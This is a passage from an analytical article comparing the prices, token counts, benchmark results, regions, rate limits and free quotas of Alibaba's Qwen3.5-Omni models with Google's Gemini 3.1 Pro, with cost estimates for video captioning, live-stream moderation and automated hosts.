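| Kind of token | Plus at launch, yuan per million | Gemini 3.1 Pro, yuan per million | Plus as a share of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image and video input | 0.8 | 13.8 | 5.8% |
| Audio input | 4.96 | 13.8 | 36% |
| Text output | 9.6 | 82.8 | 11.6% |

The exact exchange rate doesn't affect the result. Text output would cost less than a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's price only at more than 8 yuan to the dollar, and audio only at more than 24.8.

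Text output costs slightly more than a tenth of Google's price, but this matters little because most requests contain much more input than output. For text and images, the total cost stays below a tenth of Google's as long as a request has at least 2.3 input tokens for each output token. A request for a 1,000-token description of ten screenshots easily meets that condition.

Google also charges for Gemini's hidden reasoning, which Qwen3.5-Omni doesn't use, so a Gemini answer costs more than its visible text alone. If Gemini uses 160 reasoning tokens for a 1,000-token answer, the same answer from Plus costs less than a tenth as much. Reasoning models often use far more than that, so Plus's text output probably did cost less than a tenth of Gemini's in practice.

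With Google's batch discount, customers who can wait for their results, such as a company that processes thousands of clips overnight, pay half price for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $1 per million input tokens. Even the advertised 0.8 yuan is 11.6% of that price, just over a tenth. On its November price list, Alibaba Cloud mentions half-price batch calls for several other model families but not for Qwen-Omni.

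The comparison also depends on the length of the request, because Alibaba's higher price started at 128,000 tokens and Google's at 200,000. If Plus had the same price tiers as the text model Qwen3.5-Plus, its text and image input cost about a seventh as much as Gemini's between those thresholds, and about a fourteenth as much above 200,000 tokens, where Google's price doubled.

For the first few days, the actual price difference was probably larger than any of these figures, because calls to Plus were free and Google offered no free API access to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

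### Outside China

Google's prices are global, but the 0.8 yuan rate was for Beijing. In Singapore, the launch prices were probably $0.40 for input and $4.80 for text output, which Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus*, another directory page, also lists. Those are a fifth of Gemini's input price and two fifths of its output price. Developers using the Singapore region would therefore have saved 80% on input, compared with 94% in Beijing.

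### Per hour of audio and video

Each company decides how many tokens it counts for a second of audio or a frame of video, so customers need to compare the cost per hour of recording.

Google's developer documentation gives two token rates for audio. *Media resolution* gives 25 tokens a second for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, while *Understand and count tokens* gives 32. Alibaba Cloud counts 7 tokens a second for Qwen3.5-Omni. An hour of audio is therefore 90,000 to 115,200 tokens with Gemini and 25,200 with Plus.

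This almost cancels out Alibaba's higher audio rate. At launch, an hour of audio cost 0.12 yuan with Plus and between 1.24 and 1.59 yuan with Gemini, so Plus cost between a tenth and a thirteenth as much. If Google counts 25 tokens a second, Plus costs less than a tenth as much only when the exchange rate is above 6.94 yuan to the dollar. Adding a written summary of 1,000 tokens barely changes the comparison, bringing the total to 0.13 yuan with Plus and 1.33 to 1.67 yuan with Gemini, excluding any reasoning tokens.

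Google's figures for video are less consistent. By default, Gemini takes one frame per second and counts it as 70 tokens, or 280 at high resolution. With sound, that is roughly 100 or 300 tokens a second. Google's token-counting page lists those totals, but it also lists 263 tokens a second, the figure it gave in June.

An independent test supports the totals of 100 and 300. GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash*, an experiment by a group that analyses television news, found that a 30-minute broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high, or 106 and 311 tokens a second. The test used a smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google gives the same counts for the whole Gemini 3 family. The figure of 263 is probably left over from an older model.

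The next table gives the input cost of an hour of material at launch. Gemini's costs are ranges because Google gives two figures for audio. All the video is 720p with sound.

| One hour of material | Plus at launch, yuan | Gemini 3.1 Pro, yuan | Plus as a share of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.12 | 1.24–1.59 | 8–10% |
| 60 one-minute clips, default settings | 1.84 | 4.72–5.07 | 36–39% |
| The same clips, with Gemini at high resolution | 1.84 | 15.2–15.5 | 12% |
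| The same clips, with smaller frames for Plus | 0.76 | 4.72–5.07 | 15–16% |
| One video, sent as a single request | 0.25–0.63 | 9.44–10.13 | 2–7% |

At default settings, short clips cost more than a third as much with Plus as with Gemini, so the "less than a tenth" claim doesn't hold for them. Each video token cost a seventeenth as much with Plus, but Plus used about six times as many tokens for the same clip. Plus used 594 tokens a second for the pictures alone, compared with Gemini's 70.

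Plus gets more detail for those tokens, so comparing the two models at their default settings is not quite fair. Plus costs close to a tenth as much as Gemini at high resolution. But Google recommends high resolution only for reading dense text or small details in a video, and the GDELT Project found no benefit from it in its usual work with television news. A customer who only needs to know what happens in a clip could use Gemini's default setting and shrink the frames for Plus to 640 by 360 pixels. Plus would then cost about a sixth as much as Gemini.

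When a long video is sent in one request, Plus costs well under a tenth as much as Gemini, because it shrinks the frames. An hour of video comes to about 182,000 tokens with Plus and 342,000 to 367,000 with Gemini, which also puts the Gemini request in Google's more expensive tier. The hour cost 0.25 yuan with Plus at the reported launch rates, or 0.63 yuan if its price for requests above 128,000 tokens rose as steeply as that of Qwen3.5-Plus. Gemini customers can halve their cost by cutting the video in two, which keeps each request just under 200,000 tokens and in the cheaper tier. Plus then costs between 5 and 13% as much, so whether it costs less than a tenth depends on its price above 128,000 tokens, which is unknown.

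### At the November prices

Google did not change the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro when Alibaba raised its own. In May, software developer Willison's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) still listed $2 for input and $12 for output, and Google Cloud listed the same input rates in August.

The Singapore price increase probably came by June, when *Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus*, a documentation page from the reseller EmpirioLabs, listed the same Singapore prices as Alibaba Cloud's November list.

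The table compares the list prices of Plus with Gemini 3.1 Pro, again at 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

| What is compared | Plus in Beijing | Plus in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Text, image or video input, per token | 51% of Gemini | 70% of Gemini |
| Audio input, per token | 3.8 times | 5.5 times |
| Text output, per token | 48% | 69% |
| An hour of audio | 84–108% | 1.2–1.5 times |
| An hour of one-minute clips, default settings | 3.2–3.5 times | 4.5–4.8 times |
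| An hour of video in one request | 24–26% | 34–36% |

An hour of audio costs about the same with either model in Beijing, and more with Plus in Singapore. Short clips are now much cheaper with Gemini. Plus remains clearly cheaper only for long videos and for requests that are mostly text or images.

The smaller Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash doesn't meet the claim at its Beijing list price either. It costs 16% as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro for text, image and video input and for text output, and about a third as much for an hour of audio.

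### Spoken answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro outputs only text, so customers who want speech have to use another Google model instead of it or alongside it. The closest match is Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google built for spoken conversation. In March it cost $0.005 (0.035 yuan) per minute of audio input and $0.018 (0.124 yuan) per minute of speech output.

The launch coverage gave no separate prices for the realtime version of Qwen3.5-Omni. At Plus's ordinary launch rates, a minute of listening cost 0.002 yuan, or 6% of Google's price, and a minute of speaking cost 0.046 yuan, or 37%. Speaking accounts for most of the bill, so a conversation with equal amounts of listening and speaking would have cost about 30% as much as with Google.

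On the November list, audio input for the realtime version of Plus costs about the same as Google's March price, and audio output costs 1.8 times as much. The realtime version of Flash may be the fairer comparison, since Google's model is also one of the company's smaller ones. Flash's realtime version costs a third as much as Google's model for audio input and two thirds as much for audio output.

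For recordings, a developer could instead have Gemini 3.1 Pro write the answer and a speech model read it aloud. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS cost $20 per million audio tokens. At 25 tokens a second, the rate implied by Flash Live's price, a five-minute spoken summary of an hour-long recording would have cost 2.37 to 2.72 yuan. With Plus, the same summary cost 0.36 yuan at launch, 13 to 15% as much, and costs 2.14 yuan at the list price.

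The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* compares Plus with that speech model in 29 languages. The Qwen team transcribed the generated speech and counted the wrong words. Plus made fewer errors in 17 languages, including Chinese (0.8% against 1.9%) and English (0.8% against 1.0%). Google's model did better in the other 12, with large leads in Danish, Hebrew and Icelandic.

### Whether the models are equally good

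A price a tenth as high means less if the cheaper model performs worse. On audio, the Qwen team's results mostly favour Plus. It scored 82.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 81.1 on MMAU, which tests understanding of speech, sounds and music, and 93.1 to 88.9 on VoiceBench, which tests spoken dialogue. Gemini scored higher on MMAR, another test of audio understanding, by 83.7 to 80.0.

The largest gap was in speech recognition for Chinese dialects. On the KeSpeech test, Plus got 3.5% of words wrong and Gemini 23.7%. Across 60 languages the error rates were much closer, at 6.6% for Plus and 7.3% for Gemini. A Chinese company with recordings in regional dialects may have good reason to prefer Plus even at the same price.

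On video with sound, Gemini led in five of eight tests.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni | 82.7 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| WorldSense | 65.5 | 62.8 | 57.9 |
| AVUT | 85.6 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| AV-SpeakerBench | 75.1 | 71.3 | 65.2 |
| VideoMME with audio | 89.0 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| Qualcomm IVD (spoken questions) | 66.2 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Omni-Cloze (captions) | 57.2 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
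| OmniGAIA (tool use) | 68.9 | 57.2 | 33.9 |

Without the tool-use test, Gemini averages 74.5 and Plus 74.4. Plus did best on captions, one of the main uses Alibaba had in mind, and even Flash beat Gemini there. Gemini is the better choice for an agent that has to look things up and act on what it sees.

The report doesn't compare Plus with Gemini on text or still images. For those, the Qwen team compared Plus only with Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-Plus and found the two about equal. The case for the price claim is therefore incomplete, because text and images are the inputs for which Plus most clearly cost less than a tenth as much.

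All of these scores come from Alibaba's own researchers, and independent evidence is scarce. Dataconomy's directory gives Plus 38.6 on an "Intelligence Index" and ranks it 97th of 523 models. The score probably comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index covers mainly text tasks, so it is weak evidence about audio or video performance. But it suggests that Plus was not among the strongest models for text.

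### Newer models from both companies

In May, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, 25% less than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Willison notes that it was still more expensive to use. Artificial Analysis spent $1,552 to run its benchmark on the new model at a high reasoning setting, 74% more than the $892 it spent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google has also reduced token use for long videos with a newer "agentic" mode, which loads only the parts needed to answer a question. Google says this can save up to 88% of the tokens. PPC Land's trade news report *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* gives Google's results for Gemini 3.7 Flash on a test of questions about hour-long videos. Each question cost about $0.25 in the standard mode and $0.10 in the agentic mode, which was also slightly more accurate. At its November list price in Beijing, Plus costs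 about $0.35 for the input alone.

Alibaba's successor model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, comes much closer to the original claim than Qwen3.5-Omni now does. At its Beijing prices, every kind of input costs a seventeenth as much per token as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and output costs about a thirtieth as much. Input for an hour of video in one request costs about 2 cents, a fifth of the cost per question with Gemini 3.7 Flash in its agentic mode. Its input and output prices in Singapore are also below a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Short clips are still the exception because the new model counts video tokens the same way as Qwen3.5-Omni. At default settings, an hour of one-minute clips costs 1.73 yuan, more than a third of the price with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

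## Where the model can be used, and what is free

Developers can call Qwen3.5-Omni through Alibaba Cloud's API, and at launch anyone could try it for free in Qwen Chat or online demos. Alibaba has not released the model for download. By November 2026, free API use had shrunk to one million tokens on Plus for new customers in the Beijing region.

A model can be available through an API, in a chat service, as a demo or for download. Only a download would let a company run the model on its own computers, without paying per token or sending its recordings to Alibaba.

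### Names in the API

Developers choose a model by putting its name in each request. On 27 November, Alibaba Cloud's price list had eight names for Qwen3.5-Omni.

| API name | Version | Free quota in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3.5-omni-plus | Ordinary | 1 million tokens |
| qwen3.5-omni-plus-2026-03-15 | Ordinary, fixed | None |
| qwen3.5-omni-flash | Ordinary | None |
| qwen3.5-omni-flash-2026-03-15 | Ordinary, fixed | None |
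| qwen3.5-omni-plus-realtime | Realtime | 1 million tokens |
| qwen3.5-omni-plus-realtime-2026-03-15 | Realtime, fixed | None |
| qwen3.5-omni-flash-realtime | Realtime | None |
| qwen3.5-omni-flash-realtime-2026-03-15 | Realtime, fixed | None |

The dated names are fixed versions, which Alibaba Cloud calls snapshots. The undated names probably still refer to the same models, since the November list has no snapshots dated after 15 March.

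Besides lacking the quota, fixed versions don't support voice cloning, so a business that wants answers in its own presenter's voice has to use an undated model name. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud also typically maintained a fixed version for only one month after releasing the next one.

Alibaba Cloud calls the ordinary version "non-realtime", but it processes requests straight away. For spoken answers, the developer's software has to accept the audio in pieces as the model generates it. Alibaba Cloud's examples use OpenAI's software library, so a company that already uses OpenAI's models can switch mostly by changing the API address, API key and model name.

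The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, a news article from 31 March, describes the main additions in the realtime version. The model can distinguish an attempt to interrupt from a brief remark, and it ignores background noise. Users can also ask it to change its volume, speed or emotion during the conversation.

### Whether Light was ever callable

Alibaba's launch statement named a third size, Light, but there is no sign that developers could ever call it. Alibaba Cloud included only Plus and Flash in its model list of 1 April, the rate limits it published on 14 April and updated on 8 July, and both of the later price lists.

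Outside Alibaba, Dora gives the API name for Light as qwen3.5-omni-light in *What Is Qwen3.5-Omni*, a post on the blog of the AI vendor WaveSpeed. Dora probably guessed this from the other two names, because the post says all three follow a pattern. Alibaba may have tested Light privately or planned to release it later, but a developer who read the launch news and budgeted for Light, the smallest size, would have had to use Flash instead.

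### Regions and sign-up

Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.5-Omni in Beijing and Singapore. The Japanese edition of Alibaba Cloud's guide listed these two regions on 31 March, the day after the launch, and they were still the only ones in November. The successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, is also available in Hong Kong, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia.

The region is where Alibaba Cloud provides the service, and the customer can be somewhere else. A company in France can send requests to Singapore, although it will pay more than it would in Beijing. Alibaba Cloud then stores the data in Singapore but may run the model anywhere outside mainland China. For requests to Beijing, both the storage and the computing stay in mainland China. The April page that gives these rules also puts the realtime version's international service in Virginia, which is probably a copying mistake, since the July edition lists it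 under Singapore.

Neither region suits a company that must keep recordings of its customers inside the European Union. Alibaba Cloud had an EU-only service for some of its text models in April, but not for Qwen3.5-Omni. The successor is offered in Frankfurt, but the November price list gives its scope as "Global", which by the April definition lets Alibaba Cloud run the model anywhere in the world.

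To sign up, a customer opens an Alibaba Cloud account, activates Model Studio and creates a key for the chosen region.

It is less clear who can use the Beijing region, where prices are lower. *Qwen3.5-Omni API Pricing, Limits, and Deployment Options (2026)*, another post on the WaveSpeed blog (Dora, 2026), describes it as restricted to teams operating in China. But that post has serious errors on other points, and Alibaba Cloud's English guide uses a Beijing address as its example. A foreign company should confirm that it can get a Beijing key before budgeting for Beijing prices.

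### Request limits

As of 8 July, Alibaba Cloud still limited each Qwen3.5-Omni model to 60 requests and 100,000 tokens a minute by default. The token limit counts both input and output. It applies to the whole account, so creating more keys or workspaces doesn't raise it.

For audio and video, the token limit matters much more than the number of requests. The table shows how much a customer could process at the default limit, calculated from the token counts in Alibaba Cloud's billing rules. The video figures exclude the model's answers.

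| Item | Tokens | Items per minute | Time for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of audio with a written summary | 26,300 | 3.8 | 44 hours |
| A one-minute 720p clip, default settings | 36,062 | 2.8 | 60 hours |
| The same clip with frames of 640 by 360 pixels | 13,622 | 7.3 | 23 hours |

A company therefore could not process ten thousand clips overnight with one model at the default limit, even with smaller frames. The text model Qwen3.5-Plus had a limit of 5 million tokens a minute in Beijing, 50 times that of Qwen3.5-Omni. Qwen3.5-Omni's limits were the same as those of the previous generation of omnimodal models, enough for testing or a small service but not for a large video platform.

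Each API name has its own limit, so a customer could double the throughput of Plus by sending half of the requests to the fixed version. Customers in both regions can also use the Model Studio console to raise the token limit for some models. The increase takes effect immediately and lasts 30 days, after which they have to apply again. The console shows which models qualify, but it is not clear whether Qwen3.5-Omni is one of them.

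Batch calls are exempt from these limits, but Qwen3.5-Omni probably doesn't support batch calls. Alibaba Cloud notes the exemption for the old Qwen-Omni-Turbo in its July list, but not for Qwen3.5-Omni.

Alibaba Cloud accepts videos of up to an hour and 2 GB with both Plus and Flash, which seems inconsistent with these limits. An hour of 720p video in one request comes to about 182,000 tokens, almost twice the per-minute token limit. Even a three-minute clip at the default settings exceeds that limit.

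Alibaba Cloud presumably allows a single large request and then makes the customer wait before sending another. It also reserves the right to enforce the limits per second, at one sixtieth of the per-minute figure. That would be 1,667 tokens, or about four minutes of audio, so it can't be applying the per-second limit strictly to single requests. Developers should still test a long file before promising customers that long files will work. Requests over the limit return an error, and the customer can usually try again within a minute.

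### No open weights

Alibaba has not released open weights for any size of Qwen3.5-Omni, so users cannot download the trained parameters and run the model themselves. In its abstract, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes the model as "publicly accessible via API" and links to Alibaba Cloud's guide. The links at the top of the report lead to demos.

On 31 March, The Decoder reported that Alibaba had published neither weights nor a licence. *Qwen3.5-Omni*, a listing on the new-products website Product Hunt, described the model as "not open-sourced yet". The "yet" suggests that people expected a later release, as with many earlier Qwen models. But LLM Reference still listed the weights as "Not released" on 9 October, more than six months after the launch.

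Dora's post on pricing wrongly calls Light "the open-weight tier" and gives instructions for running it. The final command actually loads Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model from the previous generation. The Qwen team publishes that model's open weights, with instructions, on the page *Qwen3 Omni 30B A3B Instruct* on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The two models' names differ only by ".5" and the ending, so the mistake is easy to miss.

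Readers who follow the instructions will get Qwen3-Omni, a working omnimodal model that is more limited than Qwen3.5-Omni. According to The Decoder, its context is 32,000 tokens, an eighth of Qwen3.5-Omni's. It recognises speech in 11 languages and 8 Chinese dialects, compared with 74 languages and 39 dialects for the newer model. A company that tested it thinking it was Qwen3.5-Omni could easily decide that the newer model was not good enough.

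The post's hardware advice has the same problem. Dora writes that Plus has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single 80 GB graphics card if they are compressed, but that figure belongs to the older model. The Qwen team says Qwen3.5-Omni has "hundreds of billions of parameters". Even at one byte each, 200 billion parameters would take up 200 GB and need several such cards. Dora was more careful in the other post, advising developers not to plan on open weights until Alibaba confirmed them.

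Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni in September 2025. The Decoder dates it to April 2025, probably by mistake, since the earliest dated version of Qwen3-Omni-Flash on Model Studio is from 15 September. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Qwen3-Omni as open-weights. Dora gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification.

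According to the same DeepLearning.AI item, Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest text model at the time, in 2025, as it had with earlier Max models. But it published weights for the Qwen3.5 text models, so Qwen3.5-Omni differed from the rest of its generation.

Resellers such as AIMLAPI also offer Qwen3.5-Omni, but they don't have the weights, so they presumably pass requests on to Alibaba Cloud. A business that can't send its recordings to another company therefore has to use Qwen3-Omni or another open model.

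### Qwen Chat

The Decoder listed Qwen Chat as one of the places to use Qwen3.5-Omni but did not specify which size Qwen Chat ran. If it ran Plus, a company deciding whether to buy API access could not take a good summary there as proof that Flash, at about a third of the price, could do the same job.

Qwen Chat and the realtime API may also have offered different features. According to The Decoder, the Qwen team said interruption handling, voice control and voice cloning were available through the realtime API. It is unclear whether Qwen Chat offered all of them, or whether its users could hold live voice and video calls with this model. Anyone building a voice assistant would do better to test the realtime API directly.

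It is also unclear from the launch coverage whether free use of Qwen Chat is unlimited or available in every country. Alibaba Cloud's rules on where it stores API data may not apply to the chat service. A company should read Qwen Chat's current terms before anyone uploads a customer's call or an unpublished video, and a public video is safer for testing.

The service may have changed since the launch. In August, Qwen's website was titled "Qwen Studio", and its description covered a chatbot, image and video understanding, document processing and web search. Alibaba may have renamed Qwen Chat or reorganised its products. The description doesn't mention live speech or name the models behind the service. Alibaba may have replaced Qwen3.5-Omni there after releasing its successor in September, so people who want to test this model should check the model name on the website first.

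### The demos

The Qwen team also put demos on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a Chinese website for sharing models. The technical report links to both, each under the name "Qwen3.5-Omni-Online-Demo". Product Hunt also mentions an "offline" demo on Hugging Face, where users probably upload a recording instead of talking live. "Offline" can't mean that the model runs on the user's own computer, because that would require the weights.

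The demos may have added to the confusion about open weights. Hugging Face hosts both downloadable models and web demos, and a demo can send each request to a company's own servers. A Hugging Face page named Qwen3.5-Omni is therefore not evidence that the model can be downloaded.

A demo is useful for a quick test on a short recording but unsuitable for a business to build on. The technical report directs readers to the API for regular access, and the demos may no longer work as they did at launch.

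### The free quota

Under the November price list, new API customers get one million free tokens for Plus and another million for its realtime version. They can use these tokens only in the Beijing region. This quota is separate from the free preview in the spring.

There is no free quota for Flash, for the fixed versions (those with a date in the model name), or for any request to Singapore. A developer who picks Flash for a first test because it is cheaper may not expect to be charged. A new customer pays nothing to send a test recording to qwen3.5-omni-plus in Beijing, but pays full price to send the same recording to a fixed version.

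By November 2026, Alibaba Cloud offered no free quota for Qwen3.5-Omni outside Beijing. The November list gives a single figure of one million tokens, which probably covers input and output together. Dora's earlier post on pricing described a free quota in Singapore of one million input tokens and one million output tokens. Alibaba Cloud offered that quota for the text model Qwen3-Max in December 2025, so Dora may have been right at the time or may have assumed that the same rule applied to Qwen3.5-Omni.

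The quota lasts 90 days from when the customer activates Model Studio, when Alibaba releases the model or when it approves an application for access, whichever is latest. A customer who activates Model Studio on 1 December 2026 has until 1 March 2027. For existing customers at the launch on 30 March, the 90 days ended in late June. Part of that period overlapped with the free preview, so some of them probably got little benefit from the quota.

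Alibaba Cloud (2025) applied the 90-day period to customers who first activated Model Studio after 11:00 on 8 September 2025. Earlier customers kept their existing quotas.

A million tokens cover almost 40 hours of audio recordings, which would cost 53 yuan at the list price. With an instruction and a 1,000-token summary for each hour, they cover 38 hours. That is enough to compare the model's summaries of a few dozen meetings with those written by employees.

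Video uses up the quota much faster. At the default settings, a million tokens cover 27 one-minute 720p clips, not counting the answers. Without the quota, the input for those clips would cost only about 7 yuan. If the frames are 640 by 360 pixels, a million tokens cover 73 clips. The quota is enough for a video company to check whether the model understands its material, but not to test the model on a full day of uploads.

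A program that sends requests at the maximum rate can use up the whole quota in ten minutes. After that, Alibaba Cloud charges the list price, which for audio input at the same rate is about 5.3 yuan a minute, or 318 yuan an hour. The request limits don't cap the total bill. In the July edition of its guide to rate limits, Alibaba Cloud describes a setting that stops calls when the free quota runs out. Customers who want to keep using the model after that can instead set a monthly spending limit and an alert.

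## What it cost short-video and live-streaming companies

At launch prices, captioning a one-minute clip with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus cost about 0.04 yuan, and checking an hour of live video cost about 0.8 yuan. By November 2026, both tasks cost about eight or nine times as much. Alibaba does not appear to have named any short-video or live-streaming company that uses the model.

The table gives the cost of three typical jobs in yuan, at Beijing prices. Perhaps nobody ever paid the launch prices, because calls were free at first.

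| Job | Plus at launch | Plus, November | Flash, November | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning a 60-second clip | 0.041 | 0.317 | 0.101 | 0.032 |
| Checking an hour of a live stream | 0.79 | 7.03 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| An hour of speech by an automated host | 2.86 | 14.70 | 5.21 | 0.77 |

Processing large amounts of video was cheap at the launch price if the written answers were short. The later price hurt companies most on this same work, especially for live streams, where most of the video contains nothing worth reporting. Speech was already the most expensive of the three jobs at launch, and its cost rose about fivefold.

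### Why video companies were a natural market

Short-video and live-streaming companies hold huge amounts of video that can be understood only by combining sound and picture. When a host holds up a jacket and says it is half price, identifying both the item and the discount requires the picture and the audio. lmlearning.cn lists understanding and moderating content for these platforms among Qwen3.5-Omni's main uses, along with game development and work by independent creators.

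Alibaba promoted captioning at the level of a film script, among other tasks. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the captions can include timestamps and describe the characters and how they relate to the sound. Alibaba Cloud's sample caption of a man walking down a rainy street at night uses more than 200 Chinese characters for the first 2.5 seconds, describing his coat, the neon signs, his footsteps and a low electronic hum. Wallstreetcn saw such captions as a way to turn recordings that people watch once and forget into material they can search and reuse.

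The model can also divide footage into scenes, which helps a company cut a long stream into short clips. The Qwen team inserts the time in seconds, as text, before each slice of video to help the model keep track of time. In a suggested prompt for the successor model, Alibaba Cloud warns against made-up millisecond timestamps and says that shot boundaries can be located to within roughly half a second to a second. That is accurate enough to find a product demonstration, but an automatic cut could clip the host's first word, so the cuts may still need checking.

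Alibaba and the press also presented the model as a way to check game streams for violence or abuse. Sound helps distinguish players threatening each other from the on-screen fighting that is normal in many games.

Zhidx tested captioning on a 50-minute television episode and got the result in about a minute, which is fast enough for a large archive. In the technical report, the Qwen team calculates that Plus writes 54 tokens a second after video input, or about 3,200 in a minute. If Zhidx used Plus at that speed, the caption would have had roughly 50 English words for each minute of the episode, enough for a scene-by-scene outline but not a full transcript. Flash is about three times as fast and could have transcribed most of the dialogue.

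With a 3,000-token caption, the episode would have cost 0.26 to 0.65 yuan with Plus at launch, depending on the unknown price for requests above 128,000 tokens. In November, it cost 2.33 yuan with Plus or 0.15 yuan with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

### Captioning a one-minute clip

The estimate in the first table is for 60 seconds of 720p video with sound, at the default two frames a second and 1,056 by 576 pixels. The instructions take about 700 tokens, roughly the length of a detailed captioning prompt that Alibaba Cloud suggests. The caption takes 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words.

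The size of the frames has a large effect on the cost, again in yuan:

| Frame size in pixels | Picture tokens | Plus at launch | Plus, November | Flash, November | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 360 | 13,202 | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.051 | 0.014 |
| 1,056 × 576 (default) | 35,642 | 0.041 | 0.317 | 0.101 | 0.032 |
| 1,920 × 1,056 | 118,802 | 0.107 | 0.899 | 0.284 | 0.099 |

Smaller frames halve the November cost of Plus, but the model may then be unable to read subtitles or a price sticker. For tagging short videos, Alibaba Cloud recommends a limit between 921,600 and 2,073,600 pixels per frame, with the largest size for 1080p originals. This range is well above the 655,360 in its program for estimating tokens. If the API applies the higher limit, a company that follows this advice could pay almost three times the default cost.

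Longer captions affect the cost less. Describing a minute of video in as much detail as the rainy street would take roughly 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000. That would add 0.02 yuan at the launch price of Plus and 0.08 yuan at the November price.

The figures for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash assume that the developer turns off its reasoning, which Alibaba Cloud allows. With reasoning on, the model could use about 3,200 extra tokens per clip before it cost more than Plus did at launch. For repeated input that it has cached, Alibaba Cloud charges 0.1 yuan per million tokens instead of 0.8, according to its price list. This could save money for a platform that captions a clip and then asks another question about it.

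For a platform that captions a million clips a day, the default settings give these daily costs:

| Model and price | Yuan per day, default frames | Yuan per day, 640 × 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Plus at launch | 41,000 | 23,000 |
| Plus, November | 317,000 | 160,000 |
| Flash, November | 101,000 | 51,000 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 32,000 | 14,000 |

The annual bill for Plus at default settings would rise from about 15 million yuan to 116 million. A small seller studying 100 successful sales videos would pay 32 yuan instead of 4, a difference that gives them little reason to choose another model.

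A platform that processes a million clips a day would use about 26 million tokens a minute, more than 260 times the default limit for Qwen3.5-Omni. It would have to negotiate a higher limit with Alibaba Cloud, and might get a lower price as well.

At the November prices, the previous generation, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, is cheaper for captioning a one-minute clip than either size of Qwen3.5-Omni. It shrinks the frames further, to about 15,800 picture tokens, so the same caption costs about 0.08 yuan. That is twice what Plus cost at launch but a quarter of what Plus costs now. At these prices, Alibaba Cloud's March advice to use the older model for short videos makes sense.

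### Checking an hour of a live stream

A company that wants to stop a stream when something goes wrong has to check it while it is live. The estimate assumes that the company's software cuts the stream into one-minute pieces and sends each one to the model as soon as it ends, at two frames a second and 640 by 360 pixels. Each request includes 70 tokens of instructions, and the model returns a 50-token answer that reports any problem and when it happened.

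The next table compares this with other ways to check the same hour, with the same total length of answers. Costs are in yuan.

| Method | Plus at launch | Plus, November | Flash, November | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute pieces, 640 × 360 | 0.79 | 7.03 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| One-minute pieces, default frames | 1.87 | 16.45 | 5.21 | 1.74 |
| One-minute pieces, sound only | 0.16 | 1.49 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
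| Whole hour in one request, afterwards | 0.28–0.70 | 2.55 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

Sending the whole hour at once is much cheaper because the API takes fewer and smaller frames. This is good enough for finding highlights or reviewing a complaint the next day, but less suitable for moderation.

Checking the sound alone costs about a fifth as much as checking sound and picture with Plus. A company worried mainly about verbal abuse could check all of the sound and send the pictures only for suspicious minutes. If one minute in ten sounds suspicious, an hour costs about 2.2 yuan at the November price instead of 7. But the company would miss anything silent, such as a banned logo or an obscene gesture.

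Checking 10,000 hours of streams a day with the standard method would have cost a service about 7,900 yuan a day at launch. In November it cost 70,300 yuan with Plus, 22,500 with Flash and 6,700 with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. A company that had built its moderation around the launch price would have had a strong reason to switch models, check fewer frames or check fewer streams.

At the default request limit, though, Plus can check only seven streams at a time with 640-by-360-pixel frames, or two at the default frame size.

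### An hour of speech by an automated host

An automated host answers viewers and describes products aloud. The estimate assumes that it speaks for an hour, in 240 replies of 15 seconds each. Before each reply, it receives 500 tokens of text containing a viewer's comment and some product information, but no video.

Alibaba's launch prices for the realtime version are unknown, so the estimate of 2.86 yuan for the hour uses the ordinary launch rates of Plus. The real figure would probably have been higher, since the realtime version costs more than the ordinary one on the later price list. At November prices, the hour costs 14.70 yuan with the realtime version of Plus, including 13.50 yuan for speech, and 5.21 yuan with Flash.

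A host that speaks for 12 hours a day would cost about 5,300 yuan a month with Plus and 1,900 with Flash. The bill will be higher if earlier replies count again as input. The model generates only the voice, so a company that wants a face on screen also has to pay for separate animation software.

Images could cost more than the speech. If the host also watches the product table through a camera at one 720p frame a second, and Alibaba Cloud counts each frame as a still image, the frames would add about 32 yuan an hour with the realtime version of Plus. Shrinking them to 640 by 360 pixels would reduce this to 8 yuan, and also sending only one every ten seconds would bring it below 1 yuan. A text description is probably enough for a host selling a few products that rarely change.

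If the successor's realtime version counts 12.5 tokens per second of speech, as Qwen3.5-Omni does, it would do the basic job for about 0.77 yuan, including the transcript. That is about a quarter of the launch estimate for Plus. According to 凤凰网科技, Alibaba also published Qwen-Live Harness, open-source software for realtime interaction, with the successor. The software may make such a host easier to build.

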